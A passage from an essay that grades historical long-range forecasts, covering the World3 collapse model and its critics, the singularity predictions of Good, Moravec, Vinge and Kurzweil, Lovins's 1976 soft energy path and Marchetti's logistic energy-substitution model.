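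The total error fell by 18 percent compared with BAU. But the fit got worse on food and resources, which are central to the collapse, and the error on human welfare doubled. The food error is very large. Nebel and his colleagues compared yearly changes instead of levels for food and several other variables, so an error above 1 means the typical miss was bigger than the average change. A forecast of no change in food per person would also score about 1 or a little more.

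The new setting for the average lifetime of industrial capital, 15 years instead of 2, is probably an improvement, since most factories and machines last longer than two years. Other new settings are hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect grew from 20 years to more than 110, which delayed the pollution peak by about 50 years. The time needed to develop land for cities and industry shrank from ten years to about six months. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 percent to 102 percent, which is impossible. The program selected settings that lowered the error, and it had no rule limiting this share to 100 percent.

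The result also depended on where the search started. When the team began with BAU's resources, the program ended with slightly less than that amount. When they began with twice as much, it ended between the two amounts, with a slightly lower total error. Fifty years of data therefore could not establish the size of the resource stock, which determines whether a collapse comes from scarcity or pollution.

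Every version they tried still had overshoot and collapse, but they changed only World3's numbers and kept its equations, so this isn't strong support for *The Limits to Growth*. Nordhaus had made a similar criticism of the 1992 book's sensitivity tests, saying that their assumptions guaranteed the result.

### Has the collapse begun?

In the recalibrated scenario, industrial output peaks at about the time of the study, and resource depletion causes a general collapse between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and his colleagues wrote that the timing of the peak is unreliable, because resources and pollution have the poorest data of any sectors. They added that World3's relationships hold only while the curves are rising, since a collapsing society would reorganise itself.

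They thought they could see early signs in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy and had fallen, and in the world's death rate, which rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. The obvious cause was Covid-19, which World3 does not include. By 2023 the index was above its 2019 level and the death rate was close to its pre-pandemic level.

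The data since then show no downturn. World manufacturing output per person was roughly 15 percent higher in 2023 than in 2015, when the standard run's steep decline begins, and it kept growing in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 cereal harvest was a record, at about 3 billion tonnes. World population is about 8.3 billion and growing by around 70 million a year. Industry and population are both growing more slowly than in the 1970s, but most people who expect no collapse would also predict slower growth.

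Turner's date of 2015 was therefore wrong. The 2024–2030 window has not ended, and a war or financial crisis could easily reduce industrial output before it does. But one bad year would not vindicate World3, because the scenario requires a lasting fall in industrial output and food per person, caused by the rising cost of extracting resources.

The standard run's core assumption about resources already looks doubtful. By 2000 Randers, who co-wrote The Limits to Growth, had accepted that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the run assumed, and he thought pollution, especially greenhouse gases, would end growth instead. The book's model, World3, is not much help in judging that danger. Pollution in the model has to reach 40 times its 1970 level before it reduces life expectancy by 10 percent, while climate scientists expect serious harm from far smaller increases in carbon dioxide.

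### The criticisms and the replies

Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change, attacked Forrester's World2 in a 1973 paper, "Measurement without Data". He wrote that none of its relationships came from data or empirical studies. As an example, he plotted Forrester's assumption about income and birth rates against figures from real countries, and the two disagreed badly.

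Forrester replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken one equation out of the model and held everything else constant. In the full model, food, crowding and pollution also affect births, and the complete run roughly matched the real pattern. The chemist Ugo Bardi sides with Forrester in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), adding that both World2 and World3 used historical data to set their constants. Forrester was right about the birth rates, but Nordhaus had reason to ask for more, because setting constants so that a model roughly reproduces the past is a much weaker check than estimating each relationship separately.

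*Models of Doom*, a 1973 book by a group at the University of Sussex, objected among other things that World3 underestimated what technology could do and that it did not work when run backwards from its starting date. Turner rightly dismisses the second objection. A system that smooths out small differences as it runs forwards will magnify them when run backwards, so even a good model can fail this test.

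The objection about technology is harder to answer, and Nordhaus put it most precisely in 1992. He built a small model of his own in which land is fixed and resources steadily run down, as in World3, but technology keeps improving. Living standards rise as long as the yearly rate of technical progress is above

h* = (1 − a − c) × n + r × u

Here a, c and r are the shares of income that go to labour, capital and natural resources, n is population growth and u is the rate at which remaining resources are used up. Nordhaus took a = 0.6, c = 0.2, r = 0.1, n = 1 percent and u = 0.5 percent. The threshold is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25 percent a year. Rich countries had historically managed 1 to 2 percent.

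Branderhorst replies to such critics that the book's very optimistic technology scenarios still ended in decline. For the 1972 version, this partly misses the point, because Nordhaus was talking about progress that never stops. Steady growth will always overtake a one-time improvement such as a doubling of farm yields. The 2004 version comes closer to addressing his objection, with technology that improves by as much as 4 percent a year but costs a great deal.

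Nordhaus's result also rests on a strong assumption. In his formula, resources keep the same 10 percent share of income however scarce they become, because people can always use more machines and labour instead. If they can't, the scarce resource gradually comes to dominate the economy, and output shrinks as the resource runs down. Nordhaus acknowledged this and called the question empirical. His model has endless growth built in, much as World3 has collapse built in, and both are compatible with the growth of the past two centuries. They differ in their assumptions about how far and how quickly people can replace scarce resources and control pollution.

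The last dispute is about how sensitive World3 is to its parameters. In the 1970s two studies found that changing three industrial parameters by 10 percent from 1970 onwards could greatly alter the model's results. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, an early RAND critique, concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated how suitable their model was. Rodrigo Castro revisited sensitivity in 2012 and argued that it was premature to call a collapse imminent on the basis of simulation models.

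Turner re-ran the altered model and found that it still produced a collapse, with industrial output per person staying level for decades and then falling. He also argued that an oversensitive model could not have matched forty years of data. This is unconvincing, because even scenarios with opposite endings stay close together over those years. His re-run is better evidence, because it shows that the pattern of overshoot persists under these particular changes. But Castro objected to the claim that collapse is imminent, and a delay of several decades is enough to support that objection.

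## How well did the early singularity essays foresee AI?

*The Limits to Growth* projected that exponential growth would end in a collapse. In the same decades, a few writers on computing expected growth to continue until machines were more intelligent than people. They were right that machine intelligence would become one of the century's most important technologies, which many experts doubted. Most of the dates they gave that have already passed were too early, and their forecasts about medicine, nanotechnology and daily life were even less accurate. Their best-known dates for AI, from 2029 to 2045, haven't arrived yet.

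### What the four main authors predicted

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century".

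Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but Good had only said that it was more likely than not. If he meant a probability of 0.6, his squared error is 0.36, compared with 0.81 for a forecast of 0.9. He predicted the design much better. He expected something close to today's language models: a very large artificial neural network, with many parts working in parallel, that would learn through positive and negative reinforcement and be very good with ordinary language. His engineering details were less accurate. He suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, and he thought large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but they took about twenty years longer.

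Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, concentrated on hardware. In the 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and only the right theory was missing. Moravec had seen a vision program take hours to match the views from two cameras, and he concluded that computers needed to be about a million times faster. His *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) and the preface to his *Robot* (1998) trace how his estimates changed.

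| Written | Brain's power (operations per second) | Machine | Humanlike performance expected in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1 trillion | A crash programme linking a million or more microprocessors | As little as ten years |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 personal computer | Forty years (2028) |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | Forty years (2038) |

The 1978 forecast was conditional on a crash programme that nobody funded. The later dates are for much cheaper machines, so the forecasts slipped less than the table suggests. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gave the 2020s for the hardware alone.

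Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used "the Singularity" for the point at which intelligence greater than ours takes over technological progress and our ways of predicting the future stop working. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and predicted that the human era would end shortly afterwards. AI enthusiasts had already been saying for three decades that it was thirty years away, so Vinge also gave fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

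Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who built reading machines for blind people, made by far the most predictions. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) predicts that $1,000 will buy the computing power of a human brain "around the year 2023", and that of the whole human race around 2049. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) puts the singularity in 2045. Kurzweil also bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that an AI could pass as human by 2029, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010).

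### The argument they shared

Good wrote before anyone had much of a trend to extend. The other three relied on roughly the same argument:

1. The computing power that a given sum buys doubles at fairly regular intervals.
2. The brain's computing power stays the same, so computers will catch up with it.
3. Once the hardware is good enough, researchers will find the software, either by training machines or by copying the brain.
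4. Machines as clever as people will help to design their successors, and progress will become much faster.

The first two steps give a date for the hardware. If the brain does B calculations per second, $1,000 now buys C, and each doubling takes D years, then

years to wait = D × log₂(B / C)

Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that make 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. On his trend line, $1,000 of computing provided about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations a second in 2000. Matching the brain would take 8 million times as much, or about 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, $1,000 of computing would reach that level in 2023.

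Kurzweil argued that even a huge error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would move the predicted date by only a few years. This is true if computers improve quickly enough. Moravec's estimate was 200 times lower, a difference of about eight years if computing power doubles every year, but fifteen if it doubles every two years.

Kurzweil also thought that the doublings themselves would speed up. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress feeds on itself. For computing he put this into two equations:

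V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

Here V is computing power per dollar, W is knowledge of how to build computers, and N is spending on computing. With constant spending, W and V grow exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth. The formula he printed at the end has t² in the exponent and grows more slowly than this, but double exponential growth follows from his assumptions. He fitted such a curve to 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. On that curve, computing power per dollar doubles about every eleven months by 2023.

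He also applied the idea to progress in general. He claimed that its rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This number comes from applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) ≈ 20,000. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is less than 15,000 years. Nobody can check either figure, because progress in general has no unit.

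### Which steps have held?

Computing kept getting exponentially cheaper, but the rate did not accelerate. In 2023, $1,000 spent on a graphics card bought roughly 400 trillion of the low-precision operations per second that neural networks use. That was about 160,000 times Kurzweil's figure for 2000, but only a fiftieth of his target. Computing power per dollar had doubled about seventeen times since 2000, or once every sixteen months, instead of twenty-three times. His forecast for supercomputers was closer. He expected them to match the brain by 2010, and they reached his estimate of its computing power two or three years later.

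The main reason for the slowdown was heat. From the mid-2000s, manufacturers could no longer make chips run much faster by shrinking the transistors, because the chips would have overheated. Many chip engineers expected this when Kurzweil was writing, but he extrapolated the trend and paid little attention to what produced it. He expected a new technology, such as circuits built from carbon nanotubes, to take over when Moore's Law died "no later than the year 2019", but the industry still uses silicon.

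Vinge wrote that if the singularity was never going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The speed of single processors did level off at about that time, but manufacturers put more and more processors side by side. Neural networks run very well on such hardware, so AI kept improving.

Nobody knew how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another suspected that they might be ten billion times too weak. The two estimates are about 23 doublings of computing power apart.

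Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 reached that speed, at low precision, in about 2020. But Moravec also thought a humanlike machine would need 100 trillion bytes of memory, because computers had always come with about one byte for each instruction per second. That ratio didn't last, and $1,000 still buys hundreds of times less memory than he thought necessary.

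Moravec was largely right that AI improves as researchers get faster hardware, and McCarthy was wrong that the computers of the 1970s were sufficient. But Moravec wrongly thought the hardware had to become cheap first. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to produce one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. Good had already criticised this kind of argument in 1964, saying that if a machine could match a person, one that cost twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent.

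AI companies now spend far more than twenty million dollars on training a single model, because they can then run as many copies as they like. Moravec understood this advantage and predicted that robot makers would train programs on big computers and copy the results into small ones, but he underestimated how big the training computers would have to be. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) required about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken Moravec's $1,000 brain about a century.

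In a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress depends on the typical researcher's machine or on the largest one available to anybody. If it depended on the typical machine, he said, one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. The largest machines turned out to matter most, and a few companies now own most of them.

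Kurzweil's preferred method for developing the software has contributed much less. He thought the "most compelling" approach was to scan a human brain in detail and copy its design, and he expected complete maps of its neurons and connections in the 2020s. Researchers finished such a map for an adult fruit fly in 2024. The language models came from training large neural networks on text, which owes much more to Good's idea than to brain scanning. Vinge thought enhancing human intelligence with computers was very likely much easier than developing AI alone, and this also looks wrong so far.

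Machines have begun to speed up their own improvement, which is the last step in the argument. AI systems write much of the code for their successors and do some of the research. The runaway improvement that Good and Vinge described has not happened, and whether it will is still the most disputed part of the argument.

### Why Kurzweil's scores range from 94 percent to 7 percent

Kurzweil's predictions for particular years have attracted more graders than those of any other singularity writer, and the graders disagree enormously.

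In early 2010, Kurzweil told a blogger that he had made 108 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and that 102 of them were correct or "essentially correct". By October he was counting 147 predictions in the same book. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up his well-known figure of 86 percent. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a few years. AI for Good reported that he has since told an audience that 86 percent were "correct to the year", but by his own count only 78 percent had come true by the end of 2009.

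Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the same predictions by Kurzweil. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split them into 172 statements, and nine volunteers graded as many as they chose, in random order, on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". They rated slightly under a third as true, about a third as false, and the rest in between. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. A critic who later checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia found only 7 percent accurate.

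| Grader | Claims | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108, for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147, for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's first panel | 172, for 2009 | Just under a third, more with "weakly true" |
| Armstrong's second panel | 105, for 2019 | 12% true, 12% weakly true |
| Later critic | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Part of the gap comes from loose readings of ordinary words. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their blouses. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He defended this by counting each processor core as a separate computer, as a reader of Armstrong's results complained. He said three-dimensional chips were in common use,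 but his own essay cites a forecast that one leading type would have only 6 percent of the chip market by 2015.

Kurzweil argued that his predictions were for decades, not years, so one that came true slightly late still counted. Telephone translation apps went on sale in the second half of 2009, and he took them as support for his prediction that people would commonly use such technology by that year.

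How a grader divides the text can also change the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be used for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, which makes one hit out of two, although the only interesting claim had failed. Another reader gave no credit unless every part of a prediction was basically right, and scored a sample at 10 to 20 percent, where Armstrong had scored the same sample at over 50 percent.

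The second panel gave its best rating to Kurzweil's prediction that the human underclass would continue to be an issue, which he could have made without his theory of accelerating returns. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five items, and rated all five as false. All five concern lifelike virtual reality, including touch so convincing that people would often prefer virtual sex to real sex. They are one failed forecast, and counting them separately makes Kurzweil's record look worse than it should.

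Kurzweil's 86 percent is also unremarkable for a futurist who grades himself. Andy Hines's ratings of his own group's forecasts in *more on technological forecasting accuracy* come to 88 percent if one includes the "essentially correct" forecasts, as Kurzweil did. The panels are more trustworthy than either self-assessment, because the volunteers had less at stake and Armstrong published their individual ratings. But they don't show whether Kurzweil predicted better than his contemporaries would have, since nobody asked a comparable group in 1999 what they expected. Armstrong strongly suspected that most people would have done a lot worse.

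Some readers think Kurzweil's main error is expecting change too soon. If he is ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029. If he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, they should be true by 2039. Armstrong doubted that the errors would follow any such rule. A later score will almost certainly be higher anyway, because most of the predictions can't become false once they have come true.

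### How Kurzweil got life expectancy wrong

Around 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy had grown by a few days a year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and that "now we're adding almost a half a year every year". He predicted that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year. If that continued, people could expect to have more years left to live as they got older.

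The starting figure of half a year per year was far too high. Life expectancy was rising by about 0.3 years per year worldwide, 0.2 in the United States, and 0.1 among the longest-lived groups. The predicted rise from half a year to a full year within a decade fits Kurzweil's general rule that the pace of progress doubles every ten years. The table applies the same rule to the other starting points.

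| Yearly gain in 2001 (years) | When the gain reaches one year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (Kurzweil) | 2011 |
| 0.3 (world) | 2018 |
| 0.2 (United States) | 2024 |
| 0.1 (longest-lived groups) | 2034 |

Rounding up brought the date forward by seven to twenty-three years. The doubling was an even bigger mistake. American life expectancy was about 77 in 2001, just under 79 in 2011 and about 79 in 2024, so the yearly gain shrank almost to nothing. Much of the earlier increase had come from saving infants and children, and once nearly all children survive, medicine can't repeat that gain. Kurzweil kept the method, but by 2016 he expected the breakthrough around 2029, eighteen years later than he had predicted fifteen years before.

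### Direction, dates and side claims

The four authors predicted the direction of AI very well. Singling out machine intelligence was an impressive forecast, given how skeptical some experts were. In 1962 the scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. As late as 2010, IEEE Spectrum reported objections from neuroscientists and AI researchers that nobody had the faintest idea how to do what Kurzweil expected by 2029.

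The early singularity essays look a little more prescient than they were, because people reread them now that AI has become so important. Kurzweil also expected that by 2030 swarms of robots the size of blood cells would be scanning our brains from inside. The same faith in exponential trends produced a great success on AI and a probable failure on these robots, so the success is weaker evidence for the method than it looks.

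The dates are mixed:

| Forecast | Date | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge: means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | Missed, on the natural reading |
| Kurzweil: a brain's computing power for $1,000 | About 2023 | Missed |
| Moravec: cheap hardware to match the brain | 2020s | Speed reached, memory not |
| Moravec: humanlike performance for $10,000 | 2028 | Open |
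| Kurzweil: AI that can pass as human | 2029 | Open |
| Vinge: end of his window | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. That period hasn't ended yet, so his prediction can't be settled either.

Vinge's prediction for 2023 is harder to grade than it seems, because he wrote only that we would have the "means" to create superhuman intelligence. Someone could later show that the computers of 2023 were powerful enough and that only the right program was missing. But he also expected the human era to end shortly afterwards, so most readers would have taken him to mean that superhuman intelligence itself would exist by about then.

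A forecast can be good even if its date is wrong. AI systems now outdo leading experts at some intellectual work but not at everything. If they surpass people across the board in 2029, Vinge's 1993 estimate of thirty years will have been six years too short, an error of one sixth of the actual wait, but the event will still fall inside his window of 2005 to 2030. If "I'll be surprised" means that he gave the window a probability of 0.8, the squared difference between his probability and the outcome would then be 0.04. It would be 0.64 if 2030 passes without superhuman intelligence.

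The essays were least accurate in their side claims. Kurzweil expected the American economy to grow continuously until 2019, but a severe recession began in 2007. He also expected teaching software to take over instruction by 2009, leaving teachers to look after students' motivation and well-being. Moravec hoped in 1988 that the cleaning and security robots then on sale would soon lead to household robots, but they found few customers. In 1998 he correctly predicted robot vacuum cleaners by 2005, but he also predicted multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010, and those did not arrive.

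Kurzweil made a bold forecast about cancer but avoided responsibility for it. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he said only that drugs that block the growth of a tumour's blood vessels would help reduce the disease. In a dialogue elsewhere in the book, a woman from the future tells him that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he replies that he hadn't been willing to predict that.

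Kurzweil's predictions about software aged better than those about hardware and biology, as a reader of Armstrong's results observed in 2020. Speech recognition, live captions and machine translation became good enough for daily use in the late 2010s, roughly when he expected. Kahn and Wiener's list shows a similar pattern. New software can reach millions of people within days, while a new drug needs years of trials that cheaper computing does little to shorten.

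## What became of the great energy transition visions?

Energy changes much more slowly than software, because power stations, pipelines and cars last for decades, but it has still been hard to forecast. The best-known energy vision of the 1970s came within a few percent of actual American energy use in 2000, when most official forecasts were far too high, but its figure for new renewable energy was about ten times the actual amount. Another vision relied on a curve that had fitted the world's energy mix for over a century but stopped fitting soon after publication. Forecasts of solar power were also far off, with energy agencies expecting too little and some enthusiasts too much.

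### Lovins's two paths

Amory Lovins was a 28-year-old physicist working for the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain when he wrote his famous essay for *Foreign Affairs*. *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976) described two ways the American energy system might develop over the next fifty years. The "hard path" continued the policies of the day and would require 450 to 800 nuclear reactors, 500 to 800 huge coal-fired power stations and at least 1,000 new coal mines by 2000. The "soft path" combined much greater energy efficiency, small-scale renewable sources and, for a few decades, cleaner ways of burning coal.

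He argued mainly that planners should start with what people want energy for. About 58 percent of the energy Americans consumed at the point of use provided heat, and 38 percent provided motion, mostly in vehicles. By his count, only 8 percent went to tasks that really needed electricity. A power station turns three units of fuel into one unit of electricity and two of waste heat, so he compared heating a house with electricity to "cutting butter with a chainsaw". He argued that sources matched to each task in scale and quality would waste less and cost less.

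Lovins expected the hard and soft energy paths to produce different societies. The hard path would absorb about three-quarters of the country's net private investment for a decade, put a remote technical elite in charge and help spread nuclear weapons, while the soft path would leave decisions to households and towns. He thought the country had to choose, because each path would use up the money and political will that the other needed.

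At the time of Lovins's essay, Americans were using about 79 exajoules of primary energy a year. (An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, and primary energy is the energy in fuels and natural flows before conversion.) Most official projections for 2000 ran from 137 to 179 exajoules. In Lovins's soft path, energy use rose to about 100 exajoules and then gradually declined. On his chart, soft sources provided roughly 30 percent of the supply in 2000 and virtually all of it in 2025.

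### The total was right

*What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared old forecasts of American energy use in 2000 with the actual figure, about 103 exajoules. That was at the very bottom of the range in a government review of dozens of forecasts from the 1970s. The table combines some of the paper's figures with others that Lovins quoted in 1976.

| Forecast for 2000 | Made in | Exajoules | Error |
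|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute (middle projection) | 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| Department of the Interior | 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| The same forecast, revised | 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Most official projections | 1976 | 137–179 | +33% to +74% |
| Institute for Energy Analysis, Oak Ridge | 1976 | 107–133 | +4% to +29% |
| Lovins's soft path | 1976 | 100 | −3% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, economists | 1979 | 168 | +63% |

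The forecasts were too high because they assumed that energy use would always grow in step with the economy, as it had for decades before 1973. Then Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States, prices jumped, and Americans found ways to use oil more efficiently. More elaborate forecasting methods didn't help much. Hudson and Jorgenson used an economic model and assumed oil and electricity prices close to the real ones of 2000, but their forecast was still more than 60 percent too high. Models of this type produce the right total only when given prices several times higher than the real ones. Craig and his colleagues report that later critics blamed the models because they couldn't let technology improve in response to events.

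Lovins was not quite alone in forecasting the total accurately. The Oak Ridge institute, under the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, considered the lower end of its range more probable, and that end was about as accurate as the soft path. Lovins cited this work, so a well-informed contemporary could have got the total right without accepting anything else in his essay.

The match in 2000 is also partly due to timing. Actual energy use had grown by 1.7 percent a year through the 1990s, while the soft path was about to turn downwards, so the two lines were crossing. *Energy Surprises for the 21st Century* (Lovins and Lotspeich, 1999) showed actual use still slightly below the soft path.

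The 1963 forecast of total energy use by Resources for the Future was almost exactly right for 1980, but only by accident, because energy use grew faster than expected in the 1960s and much more slowly after the oil shocks. The forecast for 2000 was 37 percent too high.

Lovins's forecast of total energy use has better support, because his reason for it also proved largely correct. He thought the United States could nearly double its energy efficiency by about the turn of the century. Forty years after the essay, Lovins reported in *A trip down the soft energy path* that energy use per dollar of output had nearly halved by 2008. The soft path implied a 72 percent fall between 1975 and 2025, and the actual fall was about two-thirds. Total energy use in 2025 was roughly the same as in 2000, although the economy was nearly 70 percent larger.

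He wrote that between 2010 and 2040 Americans should be able to cut energy use per person to a third or a quarter of the 1976 level. This was one of his boldest claims about efficiency, and it still looks unlikely, since energy use per person had fallen by only about a fifth by 2025.

Energy experts at the time disagreed sharply about the quality of Lovins's essay. Craig and his colleagues describe a survey in which nearly 200 experts graded a dozen studies from A to E. Those who favoured nuclear power and economic growth gave the essay's analysis an E, while those more worried about the environment gave it an A−. Their views on energy policy evidently shaped their grades.

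### The supply was wrong

In *Energy at the Crossroads*, the energy historian Vaclav Smil (2006) checked the other half of Lovins's essay, its forecast for soft energy. He read Lovins's chart as showing about 32 exajoules of soft energy in 2000. Excluding large dams, he put the actual figure at 3.2 exajoules, a tenth as much. He found it inexplicable that Lovins still had his "guru aura".

Craig and his colleagues give a milder comparison, in which renewables supplied 7 percent of American energy in 2000, against 26 percent on the soft path. Their 7 percent seems to include large dams. Smil's way of counting is fairer, because most of the dams already existed in 1976 and Lovins was writing about new sources. Smil's numbers are also preferable because the shares Craig and his colleagues give don't add up to 100 percent. But Smil doesn't mention the total in the passage where he mocks Lovins.

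The hard path did just as badly. Smil notes that in 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The actual figure was less than 100. The country took neither path, and Americans kept burning oil, coal and gas, but more efficiently than the official forecasters had expected.

Lovins replies that the soft path was "explicitly not a forecast". His retrospective is a self-assessment, but the 1976 essay partly supports this defence. In a footnote, he called the proportions of the different sources "only indicative and illustrative", and he made the growth of soft technologies conditional on "aggressive support" from government. Lovins says federal policy was largely hostile to them in 32 of the next 40 years. On this reading, his supply figures projected what would happen if the government gave that support, which it never did.

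The defence has two weaknesses. First, Lovins takes credit for total energy use under the heading "Accurately envisaged", and he and Lotspeich wrote in 1999 that critics had attacked him for "predicting" that efficiency would hold it down. If he is credited with foresight on the total, he should also be judged on the supply. Second, he had described many soft technologies as already economic. In 1976 he wrote that solar heating was cheaper than electric heating almost everywhere in the United States. If that had been true in practice, households should have needed less federal help.

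Lovins also expected a different mix of renewables from the one that emerged. He relied on solar collectors that produce heat, on wind, and on alcohol fuels made from farm, forest and city waste, and he listed cheap solar cells among the "exotic" methods that a solar economy wouldn't need. Solar cells and wind turbines have since provided most of the growth in renewable energy, and many of them stand in large plants that feed the national grid. Lovins had rejected huge desert collectors that make electricity because he thought they were too big and produced the wrong form of energy. The growth of renewables is therefore only partly a success for the soft path.

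Alcohol fuels were one part of Lovins's vision that would have been hard to achieve. He thought they could run the whole transport sector once vehicles were three times as efficient. Smil calculated that even then, running American transport on corn ethanol at 2005 yields would take about 75 percent of the country's farmland. Lovins had in mind fuel made from waste, which would need less farmland, but there is much less usable waste than there are crops.

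By 2025, when the soft path was to be complete, fossil fuels still supplied more than four-fifths of American energy and renewables about a tenth. Lovins wrote in his retrospective that renewables had finally taken off in about 2010, "roughly 35 years late". *The Road Not Yet Taken* (2026), published by RMI, the institute that grew out of his work, marks the essay's fiftieth anniversary by urging the world to choose the soft path now, but it does not assess the essay's projections for 2025.

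Lovins had called the soft path "a whole greater than the sum of its parts", but the parts did not develop together. Efficiency improved almost as much as he hoped, without the renewables, small local systems or new politics he had combined with it.

Other writers of the time were even more hopeful about renewables. *Energy The Solar Prospect* suggested that they could provide 40 percent of the world's energy by 2000 and 75 percent by 2025, up from about a fifth. By the International Energy Agency's accounting, they provided about 13 percent in 2000. The physicist Bent Sørensen made a forecast in 1980 that is easier to grade, because he gave shares for separate sources. Smil compared them with the results for the United States in 2005:

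| Source | Sørensen's share for 2005 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Biogas | 5% | 0% |
| Wind | 5% | 0.04% |
| Solar cells | 11% | 0.08% |

Sørensen overestimated both wind and solar cells by a factor of more than 100. He did pick two technologies that later grew enormously, but twenty years later than he expected.

### Marchetti's clock

Lovins thought a country could choose its energy future. Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, came close to the opposite view. In *Primary Energy Substitution Models*, Marchetti (1975) proposed that wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power replace one another according to a simple rule, much as products do in a market. He intended to use the rule for forecasting.

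The rule is a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. If f is a source's share of the market, then

ln(f / (1 − f)) = a × t + b

where t is time, a sets the speed of the change and b sets its starting point. The fraction f / (1 − f) is the odds of a unit of energy coming from that source, and the equation means that these odds grow by the same percentage every year. Suppose they double every fifteen years. A source with 1 percent of the market then needs about 52 years to reach 10 percent, another 48 to reach 50 percent, and another 48 to reach 90 percent.

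Plotting the left side of the equation on the vertical axis turns the S-shape into a straight line, which slopes upwards for a rising source and downwards for a declining one. The share of the source near its peak is 100 percent minus the shares of the others.

This was better than simply extending a trend, because a logistic share can never exceed 100 percent. In the 1960s another forecaster assumed that the share of energy used to make electricity would keep growing by 2.6 percent a year. Craig and his colleagues point out that at this rate the share would eventually have passed 100 percent. He expected it to reach 50 percent by 2000, but the actual figure was 33 percent.

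Marchetti's straight lines closely fitted the data from the mid-nineteenth century to the early 1970s, through two world wars and the Great Depression. He remarked that the system seemed to have "a schedule, a will, and a clock". In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) argued that this insensitivity to political and economic shocks seemed to give the model "great predictive power". They also fitted the equations to part of the historical record and checked them against the rest. Marchetti later wrote that this test suggested forecasts fifty years ahead could be accurate to within a few percent.

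In *Energy scenarios*, Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008) compared the forecast with world energy use at the end of the century. The table adds the approximate shares in 1975 to show how accurate a forecast of no change would have been.

| Source | Share in 1975 | Marchetti's forecast for about 2000 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 47% | 25% | 37% |
| Natural gas | 19% | 52% | 25% |
| Coal | 28% | 10% | 25% |

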